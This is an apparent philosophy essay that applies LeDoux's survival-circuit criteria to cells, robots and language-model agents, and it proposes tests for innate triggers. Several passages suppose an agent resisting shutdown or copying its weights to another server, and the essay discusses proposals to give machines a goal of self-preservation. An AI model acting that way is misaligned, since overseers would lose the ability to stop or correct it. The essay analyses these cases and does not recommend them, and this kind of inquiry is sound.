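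| Criterion | Chemotaxis in *E. coli* | Avoidance in *Stentor* | Stringent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival function | Met: leads the cell to food it can grow on | Untested: plausible, but no data on survival | Met: cells without ppGpp cannot cope with the shortage |
| Function-specific triggers | Partly met: innate receptors, no established learning of new triggers | Partly met: responds to the irritant, no established learning of new triggers | Partly met: detects shortages but learns no new triggers |
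| Elicited responses | Met: longer runs in good directions | Met: the cell turns away, contracts or leaves | Partly met: adjusts the cell's chemistry but produces no behaviour |
| Global mobilization | Untested: experiments recorded only swimming | Partly met: feeding stops during a contraction | Met: resources shift from growth to repairing the shortage |
| Action readiness | Not met: the signal changes one motor switch | Met: several different actions become more likely | Partly met: several similar chemical pathways become more active |
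| Identifiable circuit | Met: mutations abolish steering and spare swimming | Untested: the mechanism is unknown | Met: removing RelA abolishes the response to missing amino acids |

Chemotaxis is the strongest candidate for a survival circuit, though a minimal one, and the evidence for its circuit is unusually strong. In the 1960s Adler and his colleagues isolated 40 mutants that swam vigorously but could not steer. The one they studied most closely had a more selective defect than most brain lesions produce in rats. It had normal flagella, grew at the normal rate and consumed serine but did not swim toward it.

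The memory provided by methylation does not count as learning under the criterion for triggers. It lets the cell compare two moments, but it doesn't turn a neutral chemical into an attractant. LeDoux says that bacteria may be capable of simple learning, but that this "is not well established". Claims of associative learning in ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor*, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

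*Stentor* scores highest on action readiness, because the same irritant makes several different movements more likely. Before stimulation, Dexter and colleagues saw any of the four behaviours in only 10 of 70 observations, and it was almost always a mild one. However, readiness in a rat outlasts the trigger and changes how the animal responds to other things, and the experiment did not test for that. There is also no evidence yet about the mechanism. The cell's membrane and the skeleton beneath it are the most likely places to look, but nobody has shown that interfering with either changes the order of the responses.

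The stringent response scores highest on global mobilization, the criterion that looked hardest for a simple organism to meet. If one small molecule can redirect activity throughout a cell, global mobilization doesn't require a brain or even much machinery. However, the stringent response lacks the arousal and focused attention that accompany mobilization in a mammal.

*E. coli* has both the steering and the global response, but separate mechanisms produce them. In a rat, by contrast, the defence circuit both produces the freezing and starts the wider mobilization. So even in living things, the six properties do not always occur together. This makes it harder to apply Scarantino's cluster model to survival circuits, at least if cells are supposed to have such circuits.

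### Does a circuit need neurons?

LeDoux would probably not call any of these mechanisms a survival circuit. In 2012 he traced survival circuits back to "primordial mechanisms" in early life, but he attributed the circuits themselves only to complex animals. The innate triggers he describes also depend on synapses, which bacteria lack. In his three-level scheme of 2022, bacteria have survival functions and survival behaviours but no survival circuits, because the circuits are neural.

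An organism could have survival needs without having a survival circuit, just as organisms needed oxygen long before any of them had lungs. Nobody calls a cell membrane a lung because oxygen passes through it. But "survival circuit" could be a narrow term like "lung" or a broader one like "respiratory organ", which covers both lungs and gills. On the narrow reading, a survival circuit has to be made of neurons, while the broad reading includes any mechanism with the right organization.

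LeDoux's wording favours the narrow reading, and so do the differences between animals and bacteria. He points out that animals have specialized sense organs and effectors, and a central nervous system to coordinate them. A bacterium has far less to coordinate. Calling both mechanisms "circuits" could hide how much evolution added in animals.

It is hard to say which feature of neurons is supposed to matter. It can't be electrical signalling, because ciliates have that too. When *Paramecium* hits an obstacle, the voltage across its membrane changes, and the size of the change corresponds to how long it swims backward. Synapses are a better candidate, since the brain can strengthen one connection without changing others, which is how an animal learns to treat a tone as a threat. But the criterion for triggers already tests for that kind of learning, and the criterion for global mobilization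 tests for coordination across the body. If neurons matter because of the abilities they make possible, we can look for those abilities directly, in any material.

Jennings would have had some sympathy with this, since he believed, according to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, that the mechanisms of animal behaviour were elaborated forms of those in simpler organisms. His opponent Jacques Loeb explained much of the behaviour of simple organisms as movement forced on them by light, gravity or chemicals. The work on chemotaxis supports Jennings at least in showing that something inside the cell processes the stimulus. Serine was evenly distributed in Macnab and Koshland's solution, so it could not have pushed the bacteria in any direction.

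The narrow reading excludes electronic robots by definition, along with artificial neural networks, whose "neurons" are numbers in a computer. Even an exact electronic copy of a rat's defence circuit would not qualify, though living neurons grown in a dish and wired to a robot might. Engineers could still test whether the electronic copy detects threats, changes the robot's priorities and depends on a mechanism they can disable, but they would need another name for what they found. Anyone who applies the criteria to machines therefore has to adopt the broad reading and admit that it goes further than LeDoux did.

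A broad reading of the criteria could include too much. *E. coli* also has systems that respond to heat and to a lack of phosphate. Plants close the pores in their leaves during drought. If all of these are survival circuits, the term means little more than "biological regulation".

LeDoux's 2012 paper suggests one restriction by placing survival circuits among the functions that an organism achieves "through behavioral interactions with the environment". Requiring at least part of the response to be behaviour would exclude the stringent response, which would become a comparison case for mobilization. Chemotaxis would still qualify, and so would *Stentor* if it scores well on the criteria not yet tested. Excluding the stringent response seems reasonable, because a term that covered every adjustment of a cell's chemistry would be no use for identifying anything in a machine.

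When a laptop's battery is almost empty, the laptop saves the contents of its memory, suspends every program and switches itself off. It has a built-in trigger, a suitable response, a shift of resources across the whole system and a mechanism that an engineer could disable. The restriction excludes it because, like the stringent response, it lacks behaviour. If someone gave the laptop wheels and a program for finding a socket, the restriction would no longer exclude it. Whether it had a survival circuit would then depend on whether an empty battery threatens its survival. A laptop with an empty battery works again once someone plugs it in, whereas food cannot revive a bacterium that has starved to death.

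## Deciding what a machine has to survive

Whether an empty battery threatens the wheeled laptop depends on what we mean by "the laptop". The hardware works again after charging, but an unsaved session is lost permanently. So before testing the laptop's search for a socket, we have to say whether the hardware or the session is supposed to survive. We also have to name the protected variable, meaning the quantity that must stay within bounds for the hardware or session to keep existing or working. And we need a reason to call protecting that variable the component's function rather than a lucky side effect.

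### The system and its protected variable

In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, the physicist Gros (2009) calls such quantities "survival variables" and defines a survival instinct as the task of keeping them within a preset range. Examples are blood sugar in animals and battery charge in robots. Gros also includes a chess program's chance of winning, which seems too permissive. Losing doesn't end the program, which can play again a second later, and the game ends whether the program wins or loses. A protected variable should be tied to an event that would end the system, or at least stop it working.

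Biologists rarely have to decide which part of an animal has to survive, because its metabolism, body and memories usually end together. The corresponding parts of a machine can end separately, especially in a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps through tools or in a simulated world. The model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, can exist in many copies, and each copy can run many processes at once.

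| What has to survive | Protected variable | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile robot as a running machine | Battery charge | The battery runs down |
| A mobile robot as a body | Integrity of its parts | A fall damages it beyond repair |
| An agent's running process | Access to memory and processors | An operator stops the process |
| An agent's conversation | The stored text that the model reads at each step | Someone deletes the text |
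| An agent's weights | At least one intact copy | Someone deletes or overwrites the last copy |
| The deployed product | Demand, and permission to run it | The company withdraws it |

The same behaviour can protect one unit and endanger another. A robot that crosses rough ground to reach its charger protects its charge but risks its body. If an agent copies its weights to another server and then shuts down, the weights are safer but the process ends. When a company replaces the model behind its chat service with a newer one, the product continues with different weights.

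The tester has to choose the unit whose survival counts before seeing the behaviour. Almost anything a machine does preserves something, so a tester who chooses afterward can almost always find a unit that the behaviour happened to protect.

### Selected functions and causal roles

A part can help a system survive without having that as its function. A robot's white casing may keep it cooler in the sun, even if the manufacturer chose white plastic only because it was in stock. Philosophers have two main ways of distinguishing a part's function from its other effects.

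In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the view that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. If zebras have stripes because stripes kept biting flies off earlier zebras, then the function of the stripes is to deter flies, even if they also entertain tourists. Because a selected function depends on history, a part can have a function that it is unable to perform, as a broken arm does.

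*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) extends this account to things that never reproduce. If one of a kitten's eyes is covered from birth, the synapses that carry signals from the open eye drive out those from the covered one. Covering both eyes doesn't have this effect, so the synapses must be competing and not just withering from disuse. The remaining synapses stay because they carry visual information, and Garson counts carrying it as their function. He applies the same reasoning to behaviour an animal learns by trial and error.

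Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson answered that selection requires a population, a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down, and Garson later conceded that his conditions had not excluded such cases.

Robert Cummins proposed the other account of function in 1975. On his account, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system, whatever its history. This makes malfunction hard to explain, because a part that stops contributing has changed its role rather than failed at it. The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff concluded that biology needs both notions of function.

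Suppose a robot turns toward its charger whenever its charge is low. If its controller descends from earlier ones that were copied because they kept robots running, turning toward the charger has a selected function. An engineer could write an identical controller from scratch, and it would have the same causal role but no history of selection.

LeDoux identifies circuits by what they evolved to do, which is close to selected function. The scoring table departs from LeDoux again by requiring only that a component play a causal role in helping the system to continue. Philosophers imagine a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks it would not immediately be an agent, because it has no history of learning. But it would still duck if someone threw a stone at it. A test of selected function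 would exclude the swampman because it did not evolve, and that seems a mistake if we want to know how a system detects and counters threats.

So a causal role should be enough for a score of "met", and any history of selection should be recorded beside the score. The white casing still fails, because it detects nothing and initiates no response.

### Does training select for survival?

Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters the others. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating this kind of learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the function of a language model's weights as their role in reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. They also note that training differs from natural selection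 because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) draws a closer analogy, citing a proof that a model of learning, in the limit of continuous time, follows the equations that evolutionary game theorists use for competing types in a population. Garson's version of the theory is harder to satisfy. He denies that new functions arise when neurons only strengthen their connections by firing together, because that process involves no competition. Ordinary training may fail for the same reason, since it adjusts a single set of weights without replacing a competing set. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and repeats the rewarded ones, is closer to the trial-and-error learning that he accepts as a source of new functions.

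Even if all training counts as selection, we have to ask what it selects for. In its first phase of training, a language model predicts the next word, and each error slightly changes its weights. This process doesn't depend on whether the model will still be running tomorrow. Suppose some component helps to predict what a frightened character will say next, and later causes an agent to resist being switched off. The component's selected function is prediction, and the resistance is a side effect, though it may have a causal role in keeping the process running.

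The network was never at risk, but that doesn't rule out its having a survival function. A mild shock doesn't endanger a rat's life, yet what the rat learns from it serves defence, because the machinery that does the learning evolved in animals that predators killed. Millikan calls a function "derived" when an item gets it from the mechanism that produced it. A trained network could inherit a survival function this way only if its training procedure had one, and ordinary training procedures exist to lower the loss.

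Training in a simulated world can come closer, because a character's death may end the episode and any chance of further reward. Training will then favour avoiding danger because this keeps the character alive. The resulting function protects the character, not the weights, which remain after the character dies.

Developers also keep some models in service and drop others, which looks like selection among products. If this selection alone determined a trait's function, every trait that made a model popular, including good grammar, would have the function of preserving the product. The same problem arises in evolution, since a zebra's teeth also helped its ancestors survive, but chewing is not a defence. A component would count as defensive only if developers kept it because it countered threats to the product.

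A different approach does not use training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) derives a component's function from what people design, deploy or use the whole system to do, even if they don't know that the component exists. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. They didn't know about the minerals that made it resist fracture, but on this account resisting fracture was still the minerals' function.

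This account suits artifacts well, and Garson offers his own theory only for biology. But it makes a survival function depend on what somebody wants. The robot's search for its charger would qualify because its owner wants it to keep running, but an agent's unforeseen resistance to shutdown would not, no matter how well it worked. Causal roles cover both cases, which is another reason to score them.

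### A cell that steers by its own metabolism

The thermostat's survival does not depend on the temperature it controls. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates a cell that breaks down if the quantity it regulates falls too low.

Each simulated cell contains a catalyst that uses an energy-rich chemical to turn raw material into more of the same catalyst. The catalyst also breaks down steadily, so the reaction dies out unless the cell keeps taking in both resources. The cell runs and tumbles as real bacteria do, but it has no receptors. Its probability of tumbling at each step is proportional to the catalyst's concentration, *C*. A cell whose metabolism is working well tumbles so often that it hardly moves, but when its metabolism slows, it tumbles less and travels until it reaches a place where *C* can recover.

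Egbert and colleagues placed 100 of these cells on a grid and varied the chemicals around them:

- With a single source of both resources, the cells gathered around it. When an alternative food was available everywhere, they stayed where they were.
- With two kinds of food in two corners, cells gathered in both. Then a chemical that blocked the metabolism of one food was added, and the cells left that corner but not the other.
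- When a metabolic poison appeared, the cells moved away from it, although they had no means of detecting the poison itself.
- A food that cells could use only together with a second substance attracted them only after they had picked up that substance elsewhere.

In a final experiment with two resources and a poison, the cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

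Here *C* is both the protected variable and the signal that controls behaviour. Adler's experiments suggested that real *E. coli* steers independently of its metabolism, but later researchers found it moving toward glycerol, so metabolism may play some part.

The model is a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the phenomena of interest, and did not study how much the results depend on those rates. They also left out the energy needed for swimming, so the cell's metabolism steers it but does not power its movement. Under the model's rules, a cell with no catalyst left would never tumble again and would swim in a straight line until it hit the wall.

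A cell of this kind also detects danger only after damage has begun. That may be early enough for a slow poison, but an animal that reacts to a predator only after being bitten has usually reacted too late. The innate triggers that LeDoux describes, such as the smell of a cat, give warning before any harm occurs. Using a later model, Egbert (2013) found in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* that purely metabolism-based behaviour failed to prolong survival in some situations, and that responding only to the environment failed in others. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them.

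Under the criterion of survival function, the trigger can be the protected variable itself, as in the 2010 model, or anything that reliably predicts a change in that variable.

### Real and simulated stakes

A game programmer can write a character whose energy falls by one point per step and rises when it eats, then add a line of code that removes the character when its energy reaches zero. Without that line, the character could keep walking with an energy of minus 40. The metabolic model has no such line to delete, because the cell needs catalyst to make catalyst. Egbert and colleagues also wrote their equations, and the computer running them did not depend on the simulated food, but their model differs from the game in how the parts of the simulated system depend on one another.

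In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose that a machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, and they look to soft robotics for bodies that could give it that goal. Their larger aim is a machine with something equivalent to feeling, which a survival circuit doesn't need. But their case for making machines vulnerable can be considered separately from that aim.

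Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that earlier "homeostatic" systems only had to keep some arbitrary value within a range, and failing to do so didn't affect their own operation. They instead propose a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the digits affect the network's learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. Digits 0 to 4 lower the rate, and digits 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals the network can accept or reject a digit's effect. It simulates both options on recently seen images and picks the one that gives better accuracy. A misread digit can therefore lead to a bad choice, which makes later digits harder to learn.

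To change the environment, Man and colleagues repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the training data, the constant-rate network's performance fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

They conclude that vulnerability can help a learner. However, they compared their network only with ones whose learning rate was constant or wandered randomly. They did not test a network that tried a higher or lower rate at the same intervals without the digits having any power over it. Such a network might have done just as well, which would mean that the benefit came from tuning the learning rate and not from being vulnerable. The network also could not die, and the worst that could happen to it was to become bad at its task.

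Anyone who treats survival circuits as a functional kind can accept that real vulnerability is different and still argue that a simulated stake is enough. If a character ceases to exist when its energy runs out, a component that detects and counters threats to that energy helps the character continue. The energy is only a number, but so is everything else about the character. This claim is only about what happens in the simulation, so one can answer the objection that a simulated storm makes nothing wet by pointing out that it still sinks simulated ships.

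I find this reply convincing as long as the claim stays attached to the right unit.

Man and Damasio's stricter standard matters for claims about the hardware or the weights, which are unaffected when a simulated agent dies. In Sugarscape, a simulated world, each agent has an energy counter and must gather resources to stay alive. When a language model controls an agent, an agent that starves is gone, but the same weights can start another a moment later. Evidence of a survival circuit there would concern the agent in the simulation. To show that the model protects its own weights, an experimenter would have to threaten the weights.

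## Identifying innate triggers in a system that learned everything

Suppose a robot backs away from the first object that ever falls toward it. In an animal, that would suggest an innate trigger. But if a neural network controls the robot, training has set the strength of nearly every connection and may have included thousands of simulated falling objects. The criteria require at least one innate trigger, so we have to decide whether this one counts as innate.

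According to LeDoux, innate triggers depend on connections that genes specify early in development. A robot has no genes, and if training counts as its early development, that development consists almost entirely of exposure to data. Taken literally, LeDoux's criterion means that no trained network can have innate triggers.

Innate triggers give learned triggers their power, and it is easier to find a machine equivalent for this role. In animals, evolution gave innate triggers their own power.

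### Prewired responses and learned threats

Even in rats, it is hard to show that a trigger is innate. LeDoux and Michael Fanselow agree that defensive responses such as freezing are prewired, but they disagree about what triggers them. LeDoux lists several innate triggers for rodents, whereas *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* (Fanselow, 2018) argues that animals learn to recognize most threats, often in a single trial. Fanselow thinks encoding every predator in all its variations would put too great a load on the genes.

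Rhesus monkeys learn their fear of snakes, although it looks innate. Susan Mineka found that wild-born monkeys showed the fear when first tested, but laboratory-born monkeys did not. The laboratory-born monkeys acquired it quickly by watching another monkey react to a snake, even on a screen. They learned little when she edited the video so that the other monkey seemed to be reacting to a flower. So these monkeys inherit a readiness to learn about snakes.

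Fanselow concludes that rats freeze after their first electric shock because they have associated the shock with the box they are in. Researchers had for years taken the freezing to be an innate response to the shock. But rats shocked as soon as they enter the box don't freeze, and he attributes this to their not having had time to take in the box. A rat placed in a chamber at the same moment as a cat doesn't freeze either. Fanselow uses the phrase "myth of the first time" for the assumption that a reaction to something new must be unlearned.

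Fanselow's last example is less convincing. A motorized Lego robot surged at foraging rats, and they defended themselves on the first encounter. Fanselow argues that natural selection can't have prepared rats for a Lego robot, so they must have learned about it immediately. But selection could have prepared them for a feature the robot shares with real predators, such as rapid approach. A rat might respond to a fast-growing shape without recognizing a robot, much as it responds to cat odour.

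Even if Fanselow is right, the shock must have some innate effect, because it makes the rat jump and causes it to treat the box as a threat. An innate trigger may therefore be easier to identify by the learning it produces than by the responses it elicits.

### What philosophers mean by "innate"

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz observed that female mallards raised only with pintail ducks ignored pintail drakes, but courted a male mallard the first time they saw one. He inferred that the behaviour came from the genes, not the environment. His critics replied that every trait needs both. In *Innateness and Canalization* (1996), the philosopher André Ariew accepts this reply but tries to keep what was right in Lorenz's observation. He borrows the biologist C. H. Waddington's idea of canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same result despite variation in where it starts and what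 happens along the way. For Ariew, a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized.

He explains why heritability, the more familiar measure, is not a good measure of innateness. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for. If the only people without thumbs are those whose mothers took a harmful drug during pregnancy, the heritability of having thumbs is very low, even though the trait is clearly innate.

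One difficulty with canalization is that a trait's development can be canalized against one influence and not against another, so there is no single degree to which the trait is innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) illustrates this with the male cowbird, whose song depends little on the songs of other males but a good deal on courtship with females.

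Richard Samuels instead calls a trait innate if psychology can't explain how the individual acquired it. A belief acquired through perception, conditioning or inference, for example, isn't innate. But a brain injury can change someone's personality without any psychological process, and this definition would count the change as innate. Samuels therefore adds that an innate trait must develop under normal conditions for the species. Critics have asked what "normal" means here.

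Others would stop using the word "innate". Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, argues that it conflates several properties. In later surveys, people called a bird's song innate if it was fixed in development, typical of the species or useful to the bird, and any one of these could be enough. Scientists answered in much the same way. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined candidate definitions, 26 by the encyclopedia's count, and found only eight without an obvious flaw. They see no reason to assume that the eight properties occur together.

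### Five agents and a red light

Five hypothetical agents in a simulated building all leave the room when a red light flashes. A programmer wrote the rule into the first. The second has a controller that evolved in a world where agents that stayed in such rooms were deleted. The other three are language-model agents. The third learned the response in pretraining, from text in which red lights signal danger. The fourth learned it in fine-tuning, a shorter, later phase of training that rewarded it for leaving. The fifth leaves because it has just read in its log that the last red light came before a fire. Reading this did not change its weights.

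| Origin | Specified in advance (LeDoux) | Canalized (Ariew) | Psychologically primitive (Samuels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Yes, if program code can stand in for genes | Trivially, since nothing develops | Yes |
| Evolved | Yes | To the degree that it appears in varied surroundings | Yes |
| Pretrained | Only if the agent's life begins after pretraining | Highly, if almost any large body of text produces it | Only if pretraining is not psychological learning |
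| Fine-tuned | Only if its life begins after fine-tuning | Less, if it depends on a few chosen examples | No, if reward training is a form of conditioning |
| Picked up in context | No | Hardly, since a different log removes it | No |

The accounts mostly agree about the evolved agent and the one that read its log, and disagree most about pretraining. Almost any model trained on a large amount of human writing will associate fire with danger, whatever its initial random weights. That makes the association highly canalized, even though the model learned it from text. Stephen Stich raised the same problem for people in 1975. Everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but they learn it by drinking water.

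Now suppose an engineer adds the red-light rule to a single robot that has been working for a year. The robot didn't learn the rule, but didn't start out with it either. Ariew's later chapter *Innateness* has a human equivalent, a pill that gives people a language without their learning it.

Mameli and Bateson's advice to keep the properties apart is easy to follow with machines. A tester can report separately whether a response is present at the start, whether it survives changes in training, whether later training can remove it and whether similar models share it. None of these results can replace another. But the scoring table has to give a single answer, and that answer depends mainly on when the agent's life begins.

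### Training as evolution

Animals have a natural boundary between what they inherit and what they learn. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that "lifetime" and "experience" have no clear meaning for an artificial network, whose training has to replace both evolution and individual learning. Training a network on examples with the correct answers attached is called "supervised learning", but he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate.

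Zador argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections, and specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is hundreds of thousands of times more than the roughly 1 gigabyte the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring the brain, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

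Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability such rules can encode. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to approximate the resulting weights. The small network then generated a new large network, and the cycle repeated. They ran 500 cycles on handwritten digits, then measured how well a newly generated network performed before it was trained.

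| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |

Guessing would give 10 percent in each case. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance fell to that level, so the ability depended on which neurons were connected, not just on the overall distribution of the weights. In the video game BeamRider, performance over the first five episodes was still nearly perfect at about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated running animal also moved well from its first episode, though with only 4.9-fold compression.

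These results weaken Fanselow's argument about the load on the genes. Fewer than 2,000 parameters were enough to recognize ten digits in many people's handwriting, which makes it harder to claim that a genome has no room to encode how to recognize a few predators. The results don't show that natural selection would find such a compact code, because Shuvaev and colleagues passed what each generation learned in training to the next. Biological inheritance doesn't do this, as they acknowledge.

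The compressed rules were sometimes general and sometimes very specific. When only the first layer of the photograph network was transferred to a house-number task, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. But a network generated for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights.

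A newly generated network recognizes digits the first time it receives one, so the ability is innate relative to that network, even though it results from 500 rounds of training on digits. The genomic network makes the boundary between innate and learned abilities easy to see. An ordinary trained model has no such boundary, because it passes on all its weights.

A system can have innate responses without a bottleneck, however. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome is large enough to list all their connections, yet the worm has innate responses. A language model's lack of a bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out innate triggers.

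### A network that detects collisions

An object heading straight for an animal expands in the animal's field of view, its edges moving outward in all directions. Biologists call this looming. Zador cites it as an innate trigger of defence in mice, and flies respond to it by jumping and taking off.

More than 200 neurons of a type called LPLC2 help start the fly's escape. Each has four branches, each in a separate layer that carries signals about motion in one direction (up, down, left or right). The branch that receives rightward motion extends to the right, and the others follow the same pattern. The neuron therefore responds most strongly when edges move outward from the centre of its view. It sends its output to large cells called giant fibres, which trigger the jump.

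Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective*, neurons, asked whether this arrangement would emerge if they simply trained a network to predict collisions. The main version of their network works in three steps:

1. Each unit looks at a cone of space 60 degrees wide, covered by a grid of 12 by 12 motion detectors. For each of the four directions, the detectors produce a map of how much motion there is at each point.
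2. The unit multiplies each map by a filter, a matching grid of positive and negative weights. It adds up the results and a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative. The four filters are rotated copies of one symmetrical filter, so there are only 56 weights to learn.
3. Between 1 and 256 identical units face in different directions. If *r_m* is the output of unit *m* and *b* is another constant, the network estimates the probability of a collision as σ(Σ*r_m* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

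Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,200 trajectories, 4,000 for training and 1,200 for testing. In a quarter of the trajectories, a ball was on course to hit the fly. In an eighth it approached but missed, in another eighth it moved away, and in the remaining half the whole scene rotated, as it does when a fly turns. They labeled hits 1 and everything else 0, and training adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the labels.

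Training the network from 200 random starting points produced two working solutions. In one, the filters favoured outward motion, as in the fly. In the other, they favoured motion toward the centre. The inward solution can still detect collisions because an inward unit responds to objects approaching from the side, between about 30 and 90 degrees from the direction it faces, and more of the simulated collisions came from there than from straight ahead. With a single unit, the inward solution performed better. With more than 32 units, both were almost perfect. A few runs, roughly 5 to 15 percent in the single-unit case, ended with weights near zero and detected nothing.

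The outward solution with 256 units also behaved like the fly's neurons in experiments that were not used to train it. For instance, motion near the edge of a unit's view suppressed its response. The units also tracked the apparent size of an approaching object rather than its speed, although their only input was motion. The inward solution did not match the fly.

Zhou and colleagues partly built in the resemblance by copying the fly's four motion layers and the width of its neurons' field of view, but they did not build in the outward pattern. A more elaborate version of the network, which processed inhibition separately, learned this pattern in almost 90 percent of successful runs with 256 units, but in only about half with one unit. The number of units and the details of the circuit both affect which solution the network learns.

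### Is looming an innate trigger for the network?

The network alone has no triggers, because it only outputs a probability. We could test for them if the network were connected to the legs of a simulated fly that ceases to exist when a ball hits it.

Looming is an innate trigger if the fly's life begins when the trained network goes into its body, because the fly then jumps at the first looming object it meets. If its life begins earlier, with random weights, looming is a learned trigger, since the fly learned to detect it from thousands of labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues treat training as something that happens before the fly's life begins. They expect a real fly's detector to be mainly genetic, and their training stands in for the evolution that shaped it.

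As with the cowbird, we have to say which influence the trait is canalized against. The ability to detect collisions is robust to changes in the starting weights, but the outward wiring is not. Neither would be robust to a change in the labels. If the experimenters had labelled retreating balls 1 and everything else 0, the same procedure would presumably have produced a retreat detector.

On Samuels's account, whether a trained network's trigger counts as innate depends on whether adjusting weights to fit labels is a psychological process. It seems to be one if the adjustments represent a single fly learning from its mistakes, but not if they represent generations of selection against flies that jumped too late. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so his account can't determine whether the trigger is innate until we decide when the fly's life begins relative to training.

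The scoring table counts a stimulus as an innate trigger if it can activate the circuit at the start of a stated lifetime, without any learning during that lifetime. This definition is based on the role innate triggers play in LeDoux's account. As with survival functions, the table should give the trigger's history beside the score, so the simulated fly's entry would read "innate from deployment, produced by supervised training".

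If a language-model agent's life begins with a conversation, it is born with a fear of stock-market crashes, or at least a tendency to treat them as bad news. One could object that this counts too much as innate. No animal inherits anything so specific, but if one did, the trigger would be innate, however unusual. To meet the other criteria, the response must also serve the agent's own survival, and most of what a model has absorbed from text doesn't.

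### Testing a candidate trigger

The test has five steps.

1. Fix the lifetime. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, call a trait innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, which requires knowing when the origin was. For an evolved robot, it could be the moment its controller starts running in a body. A language-model agent could begin before pretraining, at deployment or at the start of a conversation. The tester should choose before seeing any results, and the choice should fit the unit whose survival is in question. If that unit is a single running process, its life can't have begun in pretraining.

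2. Test the first exposure. Start a fresh copy with an empty memory for every trial, and present the candidate once. Freezing the weights prevents one kind of learning, but a language model can still learn from the text in front of it, so only its response before any consequence follows should count. Fanselow's rats suggest a further control, which is to present the candidate both immediately and after the agent has had time to explore. If it works only after a delay, the agent may be reacting to surroundings it has just learned to associate with the candidate. The tester also needs comparison stimuli like the misses and retreats in the collision experiment, since an agent that backs away from everything new has no specific trigger for looming.

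3. Vary the training. Retrain the system from different random starting points and on different samples of data, and record how often the response appears. This measures canalization against those particular changes. It doesn't show that the response is unlearned, because every copy may have learned the same thing.

4. Remove the suspected examples. This is the machine version of raising a mallard among pintails. Take out the training examples that could have taught the response, retrain, and compare the result with a system that lost the same amount of unrelated data. If the response disappears only in the first case, those examples were its source. If it remains, something less obvious may have taught it. Laboratory-raised squirrel monkeys that had eaten live insects feared snakes as much as wild-born ones did, though nobody had shown them a snake. Retraining a large language model for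 each test is very expensive, so in practice this step may be possible only with smaller models or with the fine-tuning data.

5. Pair the candidate with a new cue. Let a neutral signal, such as a blue square, repeatedly come just before the candidate, then present the signal alone. A second group of copies should receive the same signals and candidates at unrelated times. If the blue square produces the defensive response only in the first group, the candidate has passed on its power, and the system can learn new triggers. A well-established learned trigger can sometimes do this too, so success here supports a claim of innateness only together with the second step. Failure may just mean that the system can't learn during its lifetime. The simulated fly would fail if its weights were frozen, and its score for triggers would be "partly met".

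Checking whether a network resembles a brain cannot replace these steps. The inward and outward networks detected collisions equally well, but the inward ones looked nothing like the fly's neurons, so a tester who searched only for the fly's wiring would have missed them.

The most common error in testing language models is leakage from the training text. Suppose a tester invents a poison called "velline", has it seep into a simulated room and sees the agent leave. The name is new, but the model has read many stories in which gas fills a room and people run. The agent may be responding to the familiar situation, just as the rats may have responded to the Lego robot's rapid approach.

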